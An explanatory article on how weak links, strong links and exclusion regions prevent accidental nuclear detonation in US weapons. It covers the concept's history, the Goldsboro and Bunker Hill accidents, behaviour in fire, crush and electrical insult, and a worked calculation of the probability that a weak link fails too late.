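# Weak links in nuclear weapon safety, and whether software can be built to fail first

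## What is a weak link, and why does a nuclear weapon need one?

A weak link is a part that a nuclear weapon needs in order to detonate, and that its designers have deliberately made easy for an accident to destroy. In a fire or crash, the weak link is meant to fail permanently while the barriers that keep electrical energy away from the detonators are still intact. If the barriers later fail too, there will be no nuclear explosion, because the weapon has already lost a part it needs to produce one.

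Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which supplies the arming, firing and safety systems of American nuclear weapons, developed the idea at the end of the 1960s, and new US designs have used it since the mid-1970s. It is meant to prevent an accidental nuclear detonation. It does not stop the weapon's ordinary high explosive from burning or detonating in a crash and scattering plutonium, as happened at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and at Thule in Greenland in 1968. Other measures address plutonium dispersal.

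### Barriers, switches and a part that dies early

Sandia's engineers use the definitions in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011). A *detonation-critical component* is any feature of the weapon whose loss rules out a nuclear detonation. Designers place these components inside an *exclusion region*, a closed volume surrounded by a barrier, and keep out any energy that could fire them. According to *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998), the barrier must block every form of energy at levels that could cause a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT.

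A perfect barrier would make the weapon safe but impossible to fire. The barrier therefore includes a *strong link*, a rugged switch that blocks firing energy until it receives the correct coded pattern of pulses, called the *unique signal*. Engineers choose a pattern that stray electricity in an accident is extremely unlikely to reproduce. A modern weapon typically has two strong links with different patterns. One lets energy through after a human command, and the other does so when the weapon's motion matches its planned flight.

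The requirements on all this hardware depend on the conditions the weapon is in. *Normal environments* are the conditions expected in storage, transport and use, and the weapon must come through them in full working order. *Abnormal environments* are conditions such as fire, crushing or lightning, in which the weapon need not work but must stay safe. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, gives a container dropping two inches as an example of a normal environment and a shipboard fire as an example of an abnormal one.

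The parts work together through three principles. *Isolation* means predictably separating weapon elements from energy that could operate them. *Incompatibility* means using energy or information that an accident will not duplicate by chance. The unique signal is the obvious example of incompatible information. Incompatible energy is useful because every barrier leaks a little. If the firing circuits need a kind of energy quite unlike what an aircraft's wiring carries, engineers can say how much leakage is tolerable. *Inoperability* means that weapon elements are predictably unable to function.

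Inoperability is needed because any barrier will melt in a hot enough fire or tear in a hard enough crash. If the components behind it still work when it fails, safety depends on whether stray energy reaches them in a form that can operate them. Weak links are meant to fail before the barrier does. Donnell defines a weak link as a detonation-critical element that, because of first principles of physics and chemistry, fails predictably and irreversibly in specific abnormal environments. He uses the term *assured safety* for the resulting condition, in which isolation lasts until the weapon has become irreversibly inoperable.

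In a fuel fire, heat should reach the strong link and the weak link together. The strong link should hold at first, keeping the weapon safe through isolation. The weak link should then fail, which makes the weapon safe for a second reason. A common choice of weak link is the capacitor that stores the firing energy, made with materials that melt early. Once the weak link has failed, it no longer matters if the strong link or the barrier fails too. The danger is that the strong link fails while the weak link still works, so designers would like to put the two side by side, where they are exposed to the same heat. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, compares the arrangement to a fire sprinkler, whose small tube has to melt long before the steel head around it does.

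The two most important words in the definition of a weak link are "irreversibly" and "predictably". "Irreversibly" excludes a part that stops working only while it is hot, because it might recover once the fire was out, behind a barrier that had already burned through. "Predictably" is the stricter requirement. Donnell takes it to mean certain to happen, based on knowledge and experience. He wants that certainty to come from properties such as melting temperature, electrical conductivity and tensile strength, which stay the same whatever else goes wrong in the accident. Software has no such physical properties, which accounts for much of the difficulty of applying the idea to it.

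The weapon can't work without its weak link, so a link that fails too easily would make the weapon a dud in war. Designers need the link to survive all normal conditions and fail early in all abnormal ones, with a usable gap between the two.

### One in a billion and one in a million

For US weapons, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal environments, or one in a million per credible accident or exposure in abnormal environments. Both limits date from a letter of 14 March 1968 by Carl Walske, chairman of the Military Liaison Committee, through which the Defense Department passed its requirements to the Atomic Energy Commission.

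Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, explains where the figures came from ("S2C" stands for safety, security and control). Earlier requirements had asked for a probability of one in a million without saying one in a million *what*. Walske saw how a critic could read that. If it meant per weapon, and the country had about ten thousand weapons, the national risk came to

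$$10^{-6} \times 10^{4} = 10^{-2},$$

a one-in-a-hundred chance of an accidental nuclear explosion, which no official could defend. Sandia's engineers had in fact meant one in a million per accident. So Walske kept that figure for accidents and asked for a lower one in everyday conditions, where every weapon in the stockpile counts. With one in a billion per weapon lifetime, the same multiplication gives $10^{-5}$, which he thought politically acceptable. The billion, in other words, came out of an argument about what the public would tolerate and a round number for the stockpile. Nobody derived it from what hardware could do. Walske's covering letter even expressed the understanding that the new standards would not make weapons slower or costlier to develop.

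The accident figure turns out to be of the same order, for what it is worth. US nuclear weapons had 32 accidents between 1950 and 1980. Had every weapon just met the one-in-a-million limit, and had each accident involved a single weapon, the total risk over those thirty years would have been about three in 100,000. (Several accidents involved four or five weapons, so the true multiple is somewhat higher.)

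None of the 32 accidents produced even a partial nuclear detonation, but this is very weak evidence that the weapons meet a limit of one in a million. By ordinary statistics, 32 trials without a failure are compatible with a true chance per accident as high as about nine percent, and some of those accidents involved weapons with no nuclear material inside them. Wolfgang estimates that proving a one-in-a-million failure rate directly by testing would take tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, more than the factories would ever make for the weapons themselves. Designers therefore put two independent safety subsystems in series and aim for a failure rate of one in a thousand from each. That rate is easier to achieve and check, and the combined rate is one in a million if the two subsystems really are independent.

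Both limits also apply only until the weapon receives its enabling signals. Stevens gives the example of the B61-5, the first bomb to carry the new safety hardware. The ageing F-4 fighters that were to deliver it in Europe had no equipment to send the unique signal in flight, so the Air Force chose to bypass the strong link when crews loaded the bomb. The weapons then stood on peacetime alert with one of their two detonation safety features disabled, although no part had failed.

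### Weapons that were always assembled

For the first decade or so, designers did not need weak links because nuclear weapons were kept incomplete until shortly before use. The bombs for Hiroshima and Nagasaki were assembled on the island of Tinian, and a green plug then shorted their electrical circuits until the crew swapped it for a red one. In the weapons that followed, crews kept the fissile material in a separate capsule and inserted it late, often in the bomb bay on the way to the target. Until then, as Plummer and Greenwood put it, the weapon did not physically exist. When a bomber carrying a bomb crashed near Albuquerque in 1950, a nuclear detonation was impossible because the capsule was not in the bomb.

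This made the weapon inoperable in a reversible way, since a person could make it work by inserting the missing capsule. The protection did not depend on any part melting in an accident, or on one part melting before another. But it lasted only while the capsule was out. Donnell notes in the slides accompanying his paper that a weapon with its capsule installed had no assured safety. The next design, used from 1952 to 1957, had a motor to drive the capsule into place. This was worse in one respect, because an accident could now assemble the weapon by running the motor or crushing the parts together.

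Sealed-pit weapons followed from 1957. The factory puts the fissile material inside the high explosive, where it stays. The military wanted these weapons because they needed less fissile material and less maintenance, exposed workers to less radiation, and could stand ready for immediate launch, which mattered because planners feared a surprise attack. They also made missile warheads practical, since nobody can insert a capsule into a warhead in flight.

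The drawback was that the weapon was now always complete. Keeping the parts separate had made earlier weapons safe before any accident began, but a sealed weapon has to become inoperable during the accident, through the accident's own heat or force. Donnell concludes that because sealed-pit weapons are inherently operable, they have assured safety only if a detonation-critical component becomes irreversibly inoperable before isolation fails.

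Designers took about twelve years to get from the sealed pit to that conclusion. In the meantime they relied on switches and on expectations about how burning hardware would behave. A military commission in the late 1950s concluded that the new designs needed more safety, but the changes that followed were small, and most were meant to prevent deliberate misuse. Sandia's statement of principles of October 1961, which Stevens reprints, already contains a good part of the later scheme. It calls for critical components to be isolated from energy sources, for arming energy unlike most spurious signals, and for component failures that leave the weapon safe. It also mentions heat-sensitive fuses, but it doesn't specify which parts have to fail before others.

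### Goldsboro and Bunker Hill

On 24 January 1961, the right wing of a B-52 on airborne alert failed over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and the aircraft broke up. Two bombs separated from it somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 feet, and neither exploded. One came down under its parachute with little damage. The other fell free and broke apart in waterlogged farmland, where the Air Force dug to fifty feet but did not recover a piece containing uranium.

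Much of what happened to the bombs at Goldsboro would also have happened in a real attack. Some safety devices of the period worked by sensing the conditions of delivery, on the assumption that only an attack would produce them. But a bomb also falls when its aircraft breaks up, and its parachute may open. Donnell says the accident taught that an accident may mimic the flight environment, and he credits this lesson with the eventual move to a unique signal that conveys unambiguous human intent. The move was slow, and the principles Sandia issued in 1961, nine months after the crash, still recommend drawing arming energy from environments that "tend to be unique" to the weapon's normal delivery.

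The official histories used here leave out how close the Goldsboro bombs came to detonation. Stevens writes that classification rules barred him from discussing the examination of the recovered parts. He does record that Sandia had already designed a modification that would have improved the bombs' response to the accident, and that the modification kits were in the supply pipeline on the day of the crash. The Air Force then took that type of bomb off alert until the modification was done.

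The second accident happened on 8 December 1964 at Bunker Hill Air Force Base in Indiana. A B-58 bomber was taxiing on ice behind another aircraft when the other aircraft's jet blast pushed it off the taxiway. Its landing gear struck a concrete electrical box and the bomber caught fire. Parts of the nuclear weapons on board burned, and contamination stayed in the immediate area.

This accident showed that hazards can combine. The weapons went from severe cold to intense heat in a single event, which, according to Wolfgang, their designers had not anticipated. Donnell argues more generally that fire, crush, shock and stray electricity can all occur in one accident, and that a designer should assume they occur together, or one after another in the worst possible order. Listing likely accidents and designing for each is therefore not enough, because the list will always be missing something.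 A designer can instead require that the weapon's parts fail in the right order in any accident, including those nobody listed.

How much anyone learned from Bunker Hill at the time is less clear. Stevens, who was at Sandia then, recalls no particular concern among its weapon developers about how hardware behaves in accidents. He also counts four bombs on the aircraft, while the Defense Department's summary lists five. The account in which the accidents led to an insight and then a redesign comes from papers that Sandia engineers wrote more than forty years later. It is probably right about what the accidents mean, but less reliable about what motivated people in 1964. The crashes at Palomares and Thule, which contaminated foreign soil and sea ice at great expense, seem to have done more to attract money and senior attention.

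### Parts that did not fail safe

Before 1969, the case for a weapon's safety in a fire rested on a few simple beliefs. Solder melts, so soldered joints would separate and break the circuits. Insulation burns, so wires would short to ground, and a weapon with its firing circuit shorted to ground would be a dud. Plummer and Greenwood write that engineers were expecting the accident to make a safety device out of charred insulation and melted solder. Analysts fed these assumptions into large probability tables and increasingly elaborate computer models, but according to Plummer and Greenwood, some had no technical basis and a few were grossly misleading. A short to ground may not disable the weapon, because the current can do further damage and open new paths.

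Stevens describes the tests that showed this. From 1969 to 1971, his safety staff and Sandia's materials specialists heated bare samples, such as the plastic coatings of copper wires. They spent the next year and a half testing components in their protective plastic, such as circuit boards. Their first plan, which he calls naive, was to produce a handbook where designers could look up how each material behaves in a fire. Instead, they found that organic insulation becomes a conductor as it chars. They came to expect short circuits in every combination of circuit board and plastic they tested, within a certain range of temperature and time. In a fire, a circuit diagram therefore no longer shows correctly which points are connected.

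In one test, the testers sent a very high current through a ground circuit on an encapsulated board and then cut away the plastic. Charring and splattered metal had connected circuits that should have been separate. The board belonged to the W72, a weapon type that had just entered production. Sandia's management immediately pressed for a halt to production and a recall of the few finished units, and engineers added fuses to limit the current.

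Donnell reports that the electrical switches that replaced the red and green plugs also performed unpredictably under abnormal conditions, and could let power already present on the aircraft or missile reach the weapon's charging circuits. Donnell counts 25 of these ready/safe switches that operated inadvertently during everyday handling between 1961 and 1981, through equipment malfunction or human error.

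The tests show that nobody could predict what a fire would do to a weapon, not that a fire would usually have armed one. For a standard of one in a million, that uncertainty is nearly as bad. If engineers cannot trust ordinary parts to fail safe, their remaining option is to choose a part whose failure they understand and make sure it fails first.

### Who thought of it, and when

Stevens writes that the idea of a "weak-link/strong-link/exclusion region" existed by mid-1969. An internal Sandia paper set it out in April 1970, and he briefed the Military Liaison Committee on it that November. The idea therefore came before most of the test results now used to justify it. Tests run during the same period confirmed that it was needed, but they cannot have been its main source.

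By his own account, the idea came more from despair about calculation. Contractors were claiming probabilities as small as $10^{-11}$ for events on which no data existed. To see whether an exact analysis was feasible, his staff used Sandia's fastest scientific computer to list the ways the wiring of an imaginary electric stove could go wrong, in a project called HOTPOINT. There were far too many failure paths to deal with, and a weapon could only be worse. They therefore looked for a design simple enough that nobody would need the full list. Instead of asking how a system would behave in a fire, which had no manageable answer, they asked whether it would behave as they had predicted. That question might be answerable if they designed a few parts to make the prediction come true. He imagined laying those parts on a table, stating what each would do, and inviting sceptics to prove him wrong.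 Although the scheme grew out of distrust of tiny probabilities, it now has to demonstrate one.

A group at Sandia invented the weak link. In 1968 Jack Howard, the vice president in charge of weapon development, gave nuclear safety its own department and appointed William Stevens to head it. Stanley Spray, an electrical engineer who had worked on bomb circuits since the 1950s, led the division that developed the idea. Its technical staff of about six included Alan Fine, Jack Hickman, James McClure, Glenn Norris and Jay Grear. Stevens recalls that the group had two years to find an improvement of orders of magnitude or it would disband. He names no single inventor, and Spray's biography in the same volume credits the division as a whole. The unique signal has a separate, slightly older origin. In 1967 Robert Peurifoy, another Sandia manager, was already arguing for safety switches that would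 respond only to a special signal, not to a plain 28-volt supply.

Nearly all the evidence about the origin of the idea comes from one participant, who ran the department and wrote some thirty years later. He says he could find no document listing the guidelines he gave his staff and reconstructed them from memory. His references list the April 1970 paper as secret, and the public has only a censored version of his history. The dates of the paper and the briefing are probably right, since he cites documents for both, but there is only his word for "mid-1969".

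## How does a weak link fail in fire, crush or electrical insult?

Weapon engineers use the word *insult* for any damaging exposure, such as heat, force or stray current. Fire is the insult they describe most fully. Helton, Johnson and Oberkampf (2004), in *Probability of Loss of Assured Safety in Temperature Dependent Systems*, explain it with a circuit containing one strong link and one weak link. A firing signal has to pass through both to reach the weapon. The strong link is a switch that normally stands open, and in a circuit an open switch blocks current. The weak link normally lets current through. (Some Sandia engineers compare the strong link to a vault door, which reverses the words, since an open door lets things in. Here an open strong link is always a blocking one.)

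### Two links in a fire

Before the fire, the weak link is intact and the strong link is open, so the weapon is safe through isolation. If the correct signal closed the strong link at this point, the weapon could detonate, as its designers intend for wartime.

A fire heats both links. The weak link reaches its failure temperature while the strong link still holds, so the circuit is broken in two places. If the fire continues, the strong link eventually fails too and can let current through, but the failed weak link keeps the circuit from working. The weapon therefore stays safe however long the fire lasts and whatever stray electricity reaches it.

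| Weak link | Strong link | State of the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Open | Safe through isolation |
| Failed | Open | Safe through isolation and inoperability |
| Failed | Closed | Safe through inoperability |
| Intact | Closed | Able to fire |

The bottom row covers both a weapon that its crew has deliberately enabled and a weapon whose strong link failed too early in an accident, which are electrically the same. A long enough fire will destroy both links in either order and leave the weapon inoperable. But if the strong link fails first, the weapon could respond to stray energy until the weak link fails too.

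Helton and colleagues point out that a weapon will not necessarily operate if its strong link fails first. Energy of the right kind would still have to arrive before the weak link failed too. They nevertheless count the strong link failing first as a loss of assured safety, because nobody can then guarantee the outcome. They also call "weak link failure" an oxymoron, because the part succeeds as a safety feature by failing as a device.

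Their diagram shows the strong link failing by closing, which is a pessimistic assumption. Weaver, in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, describes a strong link as a mechanical switch that should stay in its safe state even when an accident ruins it, so a burned strong link may go on blocking current. Wolfgang is more guarded, and says that in a fuel fire the strong links pass from a known level of safety to an unknown, lower one. If nobody knows what a burned strong link will do, a guarantee has to cover the worst case, which is that it closes.

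A firing capacitor can serve as the weak link. Sandia Lab News (2013) explains that in the normal sequence, energy flows from a battery into the capacitor once the strong links have received their signals. The capacitor stores electric charge on conducting surfaces separated by an insulating material, and if that structure melts, it can no longer hold a charge. The weapon then cannot turn battery power into a firing pulse, even if the battery still works and the strong links have failed.

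Wolfgang illustrates this with a drawing in which the weak link is an ice-cream bar and one of the strong links is a combination lock. The firing signals can pass only if the bar is intact and has the right size and shape. In a fire, the ice-cream bar would melt before the steel lock. This contest is known informally as the "thermal race".

### What the part has to be like

A weak link must be a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate. Many parts melt early in a fire, but most of them make no difference to the weapon's safety. A capacitor is critical only if the detonators cannot draw their energy from another source, and this limits what it can protect against.

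The part also has to fail without help. In *Nuclear Safety Design Principles & the Concept of Independence* (2014), Brewer, a Sandia safety engineer, calls a safety feature *passive* if it works without outside power or signals and without having to detect the danger. An *active* feature must sense the danger and then respond. In cars, for example, a racing driver's restraints are passive and an airbag is active. A capacitor that fails by melting is passive because it needs only the heat. An active weak link could instead use a heat sensor to trigger a device that wrecks the capacitor, but in a crash it would need a working sensor, an unbroken wire and a source of power, inside a weapon that spends most of its life switched off.

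Published descriptions differ on whether a weak link is passive or active. *Weak link-strong link*, an article in the online encyclopedia Citizendium, describes a device that opens the firing circuit when it receives a warning sign such as a puncture or a high temperature. That is an active feature, which Brewer would allow only where no passive one will work. His 2018 slides, *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process*, define a passive feature as one that is already in a safe state and does not have to change. Taken literally, that excludes every weak link, since a weak link leaves the factory in working order and has to change in the accident. The 2014 definition fits better, because the accident itself causes the weak link to change state.

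The change must also be permanent, and melting alone does not ensure this. In *The Concept of Independence in Weapon Safety* (2009), Brewer lists melting, freezing and dissolving among the ways to incapacitate a part, and all three are reversible. Melted material solidifies again as it cools, but it does not regain its original arrangement, which the capacitor depends on. Wolfgang's comparison applies here too, since refreezing a melted ice-cream bar does not restore the bar.

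A weak link's low melting point doesn't help if the heat hasn't reached it, so the weak and strong links have to experience the same insult. Plummer and Greenwood say that designers did not always achieve this with the first strong links to use unique signals. The capacitor that served as the weak link was sometimes too far away, so a local hot spot could defeat the strong link while the capacitor still worked or could recover.

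Finally, a property of the material should decide when the part fails. Testing the weak link in a particular weapon would destroy it, so engineers can only burn others like it and infer that this one will behave the same way. That inference is good if failure depends on a melting temperature, which every correctly made part shares. The old circuit boards had no single property of that kind, so the inference was poor for them.

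Brewer's 2018 slides divide predictability into five attributes. For the capacitor, engineers must be able to identify the property that matters, which is a melting temperature, analyse how the part heats up, and test samples by heating them. The factory must be able to control the material so that each part comes out alike, and inspectors must be able to verify that it did. A footnote in Brewer's 2014 paper explains that "certain" in the definition of predictability means, in practice, a high degree of confidence, so even a part that meets all five conditions is not literally certain to fail on time.

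### Crush

Heat is easier to design for than force. If two parts sit side by side and warm up together, the one with the lower melting point should fail first. Force has a direction and a point of contact, so a girder can tear open a barrier on one side of a weapon and leave a fragile component on the other side untouched.

In a crush, as in a fire, the weak link must fail before the barrier does. The natural counterpart of melting is fracture, and Brewer's 2009 slides list shattering alongside changes of phase. The weak link would then rely on a material's strength, and Donnell includes tensile strength among the properties designers can rely on. A part that shatters under a load the barrier can easily bear would meet the requirement, provided the load reaches that part.

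But a strong link can fail in a crash without breaking. Brewer points out that the same shock may shatter one kind of switch and flip another kind closed, leaving it undamaged but in the wrong state. Weaver reports that engineers in Sandia's early safety work found that an impact could force the older safety switches closed, and that wires from opposite sides of a warhead could come into contact. So the weak link must break at a lower level of shock than any that could move the strong link, which may be well below the level that would visibly wreck the strong link.

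The firing capacitor can in principle serve as the weak link for both fire and crush. Citizendium quotes a 2002 National Academy of Sciences report as saying that designers can make it fail predictably under high temperature, energetic impact or both. It is hard to tell from outside whether they have done so. Plummer and Greenwood's history calls the capacitor the *thermal* weak link, which suggests that other kinds exist, but it doesn't describe any other kind or name a part that does the same job in a crush.

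Outsiders learn no more from mechanical tests. In 2016 Sandia drove a mock B61-12 bomb into a wall of steel and concrete at about 382 feet per second, or 260 miles per hour. Sandia's lead test engineer said in adandp.media's *Crash Testing to the Max* (2016) that such tests benchmark the safety features designed into weapons. The article does not identify the part that was supposed to break first or report whether it did. Because the open literature gives neither the part nor the order of events, readers must take the argument about force largely on trust, whereas they can follow the argument about heat with ordinary knowledge of how materials melt.

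A crash can also pull the weapon apart. The capacitor is part of the firing set, which produces the firing pulse and sends it through cables to the detonators. If an accident exposes those cables, electricity could reach the detonators without passing through the strong links or the capacitor. Plummer and Greenwood say that concern about such accidents led Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the two American laboratories that design the nuclear parts of weapons, to develop a strong link at the detonator. This link holds a small explosive pellet out of position until the link receives its signal. Without the pellet in place, the detonator cannot set off the main charge.

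The same pellet was the thermal weak link, though Plummer and Greenwood do not explain how heat disables it. It has one advantage over a capacitor, which is that destroying it interrupts the chain after the detonator, wherever the firing pulse came from. Destroying a capacitor removes only the normal source of that pulse. Two weapon types used this arrangement, together with an electrical strong link in the firing set.

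Ideally, each of a weapon's two strong links would have its own weak link, so that one mistaken assumption could not undermine both. Plummer and Greenwood admit that designers do not always achieve this, because space is limited and few kinds of weak link are acceptable.

### Electricity

In a purely electrical accident, the weak link does not fail. Wolfgang gives the example of a transport accident in which a weapon touches a downed power line. He assumes that the crash has already damaged and bypassed an ordinary internal safety switch. The two strong links are still sound and, if they are independent, together they meet the one-in-a-million limit. The weak link, a capacitor, still works throughout, so it provides no protection.

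The layout of the weapon makes it difficult to do better. Heat and force pass through the barrier and act on the parts behind it, so a weak link inside can fail while the barrier still holds. Apart from a little leakage, electricity reaches those parts only after it has passed the barrier or the strong links. A component that then burned out like a household fuse might still keep the weapon safe, but it would fail after isolation was lost, and Donnell's definition of assured safety requires it to fail before.

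Designers therefore rely on keeping the current out. The lightning arrestor connector helps do this by diverting a surge away from the circuits it could harm. Brewer's 2009 slides classify it under isolation, since it is not meant to disable the weapon. Strong links have electrical limits as well. Plummer and Greenwood note that a high enough voltage can break down the gap between open contacts, and that Sandia developed magnetic strong links in response. These pass energy through a transformer that works only when the mechanism has moved pieces of magnetic material into place.

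If the wreck with the power line then catches fire, the weak link matters again. The fire slowly weakens the strong links while the power line supplies the kind of stray energy they are there to block, so the one-in-a-thousand figure can no longer be relied on for either of them. According to Wolfgang, the weak link will have failed long before the strong links soften, so the protection against the current then depends entirely on the weak link.

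Lightning alone can combine the two insults. To show that one cause can produce several kinds of failure, Brewer describes a single strike that causes a minor short in one part of a system, melts a second, sets a third on fire and moves a solenoid-operated part into the wrong position. He does not say in what order these failures would happen, and a weak link would help only if it were among the first parts to fail.

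### The last of four steps

Brewer's 2014 paper sets out a four-step design procedure that introduces the weak link only at the end. Brewer adapted it from a version by his Sandia colleague Robert Hillaire.

1. Make the weapon incompatible with every form and level of energy except the correct, authorised sequence.
2. Where some part could still respond to unintended energy, isolate it, or disable it in a way that people can reverse.
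3. Where that isolation also blocks the intended energy, add a strong link that lets only the intended energy through.
4. Where any of these features could fail, add a weak link that passively and irreversibly disables the weapon first.

Each step deals with a problem left by the previous one. Designers need the last three steps because some parts will respond to the wrong energy despite the first. If the first step could succeed completely, nothing in an accident could set the weapon off.

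The irreversible feature has to come last because it is the only one that permanently disables the weapon. The old removable capsule is an example of the reversible disabling in step two, because a crew could put it back. The fourth step is broader than the two-link diagram suggests, because the weak link has to fail before *any* feature it backs up, including the barrier itself, in each kind of accident that threatens that feature.

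Sandia's engineers do not quite agree on which principle matters most. Wolfgang calls isolation the first among equals, while Brewer gives the leading role to incompatibility. Brewer argues that engineers must know which energy could operate a part before they can say what to keep away from it, or at what point it has become inoperable. This matters for the weak link because when a capacitor melts, the energy that would have passed through it can no longer operate the weapon, but engineers must still determine whether other energy could set the weapon off.

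### Front door, side door and back door

Brewer sorts accidents by where the energy comes from. In a *front door* scenario, the detonators receive energy from the devices meant to fire them, or from another device inside the weapon that can. In a *side door* scenario, energy from elsewhere fires the detonators, as when lightning strikes a damaged weapon. In a *back door* scenario, heat or shock sets off the high explosive directly, and the detonators play little or no part.

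The categories can mix. Lightning might charge the capacitor, which would then fire the detonators in the usual way. A melted capacitor would prevent both that and the ordinary front door accident, in which a battery charges the capacitor through failed strong links. But it would not stop lightning that reached the detonators directly with enough energy to fire them. Protection against that has to come from isolation, from detonators that respond only to an unusual kind of pulse, or from a weak link further along, such as the explosive pellet.

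Brewer sorts by energy source because energy can take far too many paths to trace them all. He argues that nobody needs to trace them if the sources respond safely in an accident. This avoids the problem that Stevens's staff could not solve when they tried to list every fault in the wiring of an imaginary stove. It works best for the front door, because designers know which energy sources they put in the weapon and can make them fail. For the side door, designers still have to consider how the energy gets in, because they have no way to make a source like lightning fail.

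A capacitor's failure cannot prevent a back-door accident, because high explosive carries its own energy and fire or impact can trigger it without the firing system. In Brewer's account of assembly, the back door exists from the moment workers put the explosive together with the fissile material, before they add any detonators or a capacitor. A weapon whose capacitor has melted can therefore still have this kind of accident.

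A different requirement covers the nuclear part of that danger. A weapon must be *one-point safe*, meaning that if its explosive goes off from a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million. A nuclear detonation depends on the explosive compressing the fissile material in the right way, and an explosion that starts at one point pushes unevenly. This protection comes from the design of the explosive and the fissile material and doesn't require any part to fail first. Donnell wrote in 2011 that no design requirements yet existed for accidents that set off the explosive at several points, although designers had to evaluate the possibility.

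Neither one-point safety nor a melted capacitor stops the explosive from scattering plutonium. Brewer's fourth step, however, requires a weak link that leaves the weapon incapable of an accidental explosion "of any kind". A weak link that acts only on the firing system cannot meet that standard. The explosive itself would have to become harmless before fire or impact could set it off, and none of the weak links that Plummer and Greenwood describe does that to the main charge.

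## How is the chance that a weak link fails too late calculated?

Parts made to the same design fail at slightly different temperatures because of small differences in manufacture. If a weak link, such as a capacitor, withstands more heat than usual and a strong link withstands less, a fire could destroy the strong link first. The *probability of loss of assured safety*, or PLOAS, is the chance that the strong links fail before the weak links have disabled the weapon.

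With one strong link and one weak link, the calculation compares the time $t_S$ when the strong link fails with the time $t_W$ when the weak link fails. Assured safety is lost if $t_S < t_W$. Helton and colleagues place this thermal race in competing risk analysis, a branch of reliability theory.

### One weak link and one strong link

The calculation needs a heating curve for each link, which gives its temperature throughout the fire, and a probability distribution for the temperature at which each link fails. In practice, the heating curves come from large computer simulations of a fire. Helton and colleagues treat these curves as known, so only the failure temperatures are random.

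Suppose that the strong link in a particular weapon fails at temperature $T$. The heating curves show when it will reach $T$, and how hot the weak link will be at that moment. Call the weak link's temperature then $w(T)$. The order is wrong if the weak link is still working, which means that its own failure temperature $T_W$ lies above $w(T)$. The analyst works out the chance of that, weights it by how likely the strong link is to fail at $T$, and adds up the results over every possible $T$:

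$$\text{PLOAS}=\int f_S(T)\;P\big(T_W>w(T)\big)\,dT$$

Here $f_S(T)$ is the probability density of the strong link's failure temperature, which is higher at temperatures where failure is more likely. The fire affects the result only through the function $w$. If the two links always have the same temperature, $w(T)=T$ and only their failure temperatures matter.

The formula depends on three assumptions. The first is that each link fails the instant it reaches its failure temperature. The second is that temperatures only rise, so analysts replace a curve that dips with one that climbs steadily from peak to peak. The third is that the two links' failure temperatures are independent, so a weak link with a high failure temperature is no more likely than any other to be paired with a strong link that has a low one.

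### A worked example

Helton and colleagues give an example simple enough to solve by hand, using invented numbers. Both links start at 100 °C. After $t$ minutes, the weak link is at $100+2t$ °C and the strong link is at $100+2.1t$ °C. The weak link is equally likely to fail at any temperature from 200 to 600 °C, and the strong link at any temperature from 500 to 1,000 °C.

The strong link reaches temperature $T$ after $(T-100)/2.1$ minutes, so the weak link's temperature at that moment is

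$$w(T)=100+2\cdot\frac{T-100}{2.1}=\frac{10+2T}{2.1}.$$

The strong link cannot fail below 500 °C, which it reaches after about 190 minutes. The weak link is then at 481 °C and may still be working. After 250 minutes, the weak link is at 600 °C and must have failed. The strong link is then at 625 °C, so it can fail first only if it fails between 500 and 625 °C.

For a strong link that fails at $T$ within that range, the chance that the weak link is still working is $(600-w(T))/400$. The density of the strong link's failure temperature is $1/500$, because its range is 500 degrees wide. So

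$$\text{PLOAS}=\int_{500}^{625}\frac{1}{500}\cdot\frac{600-w(T)}{400}\,dT\approx 0.0372.$$

The chance that the weak link fails too late can also be found without calculus. One strong link in four fails below 625 °C. For those, the chance that the weak link is still working falls linearly from about 0.298 at 500 °C to zero at 625 °C, so it averages 0.149. The overall chance is a quarter of that, 0.037, or a little under four percent.

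The table below shows the example with different inputs. The first row comes from Helton and colleagues, and the other rows are new calculations using the same formula. The weak link always heats as $100+2t$, and the strong link always fails between 500 and 1,000 °C.

| Strong link's temperature (°C) | Weak link fails between | PLOAS |
|---|---|---|
| $100+2.1t$ | 200 and 600 °C | 0.037 |
| $100+2t$ | 200 and 600 °C | 0.025 |
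| $100+3t$ | 200 and 600 °C | 0.204 |
| $100+3t$ | 200 and 450 °C | 0.042 |

When both links heat equally, the chance that the strong link fails before the weak link is 0.025. This can happen only because their failure temperature ranges overlap, from 500 to 600 °C. If the strong link heats 1.5 times as fast as the weak link, the chance rises to about 0.2 with the same parts.

In the last row, a designer fits a better weak link, which always fails by 450 °C. Every weak link now fails at a lower temperature than every strong link, so PLOAS would be zero if both heated equally. It is still four percent because the strong link reaches 500 °C when the weak link is only at 367 °C. The weak link would have to fail by 367 °C to rule out the wrong order in this fire. Comparing melting points therefore does not establish which part fails first unless the two also heat up together.

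### Fires that go out early

In earlier work that Helton and colleagues reprint, Mike Bohn started from the weak link instead. For each moment at which it might fail, he found the chance that the strong link had already failed, then added up the results over time. The two methods agree if the weak link is certain to fail before the calculation ends. Otherwise, Bohn's formula gives too low a figure, because it counts only the cases in which the weak link eventually fails.

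The difference can be large. Suppose the fire in the worked example goes out after 220 minutes, with the weak link at 540 °C and the strong link at 562 °C, and neither gets any hotter. The chance that the strong link has failed before the weak link is 0.028 by the newer formula and 0.009 by Bohn's. (Both figures are again new arithmetic.) Bohn's formula leaves out the cases in which the fire ruins the strong link but goes out before the weak link fails, which make up about two-thirds of the newer figure. In those cases the weapon has no dependable barrier, and its weak link still works, with no further heat to destroy it. A longer fire would eventually have disabled the weapon, so a shorter fire can be more dangerous.

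### Why PLOAS is not the chance of a detonation

PLOAS is conditional on a particular fire, so it leaves out the chance that such a fire happens. It also leaves out the chance that stray energy of the right kind arrives between the two failures.

In the worked example, if the fire keeps burning and the strong link fails first, the weak link fails about 20 minutes later on average, and an hour later at most. The chance of a detonation by this route would be 0.037 multiplied by the chance that suitable energy arrives during that gap. To estimate the second factor, engineers would have to predict the stray currents inside a burning weapon, and Sandia's safety staff gave up calculations of that kind around 1969. But if engineers can show that PLOAS is below one in a million for an accident, this route to a detonation meets the official limit whatever the stray currents are.

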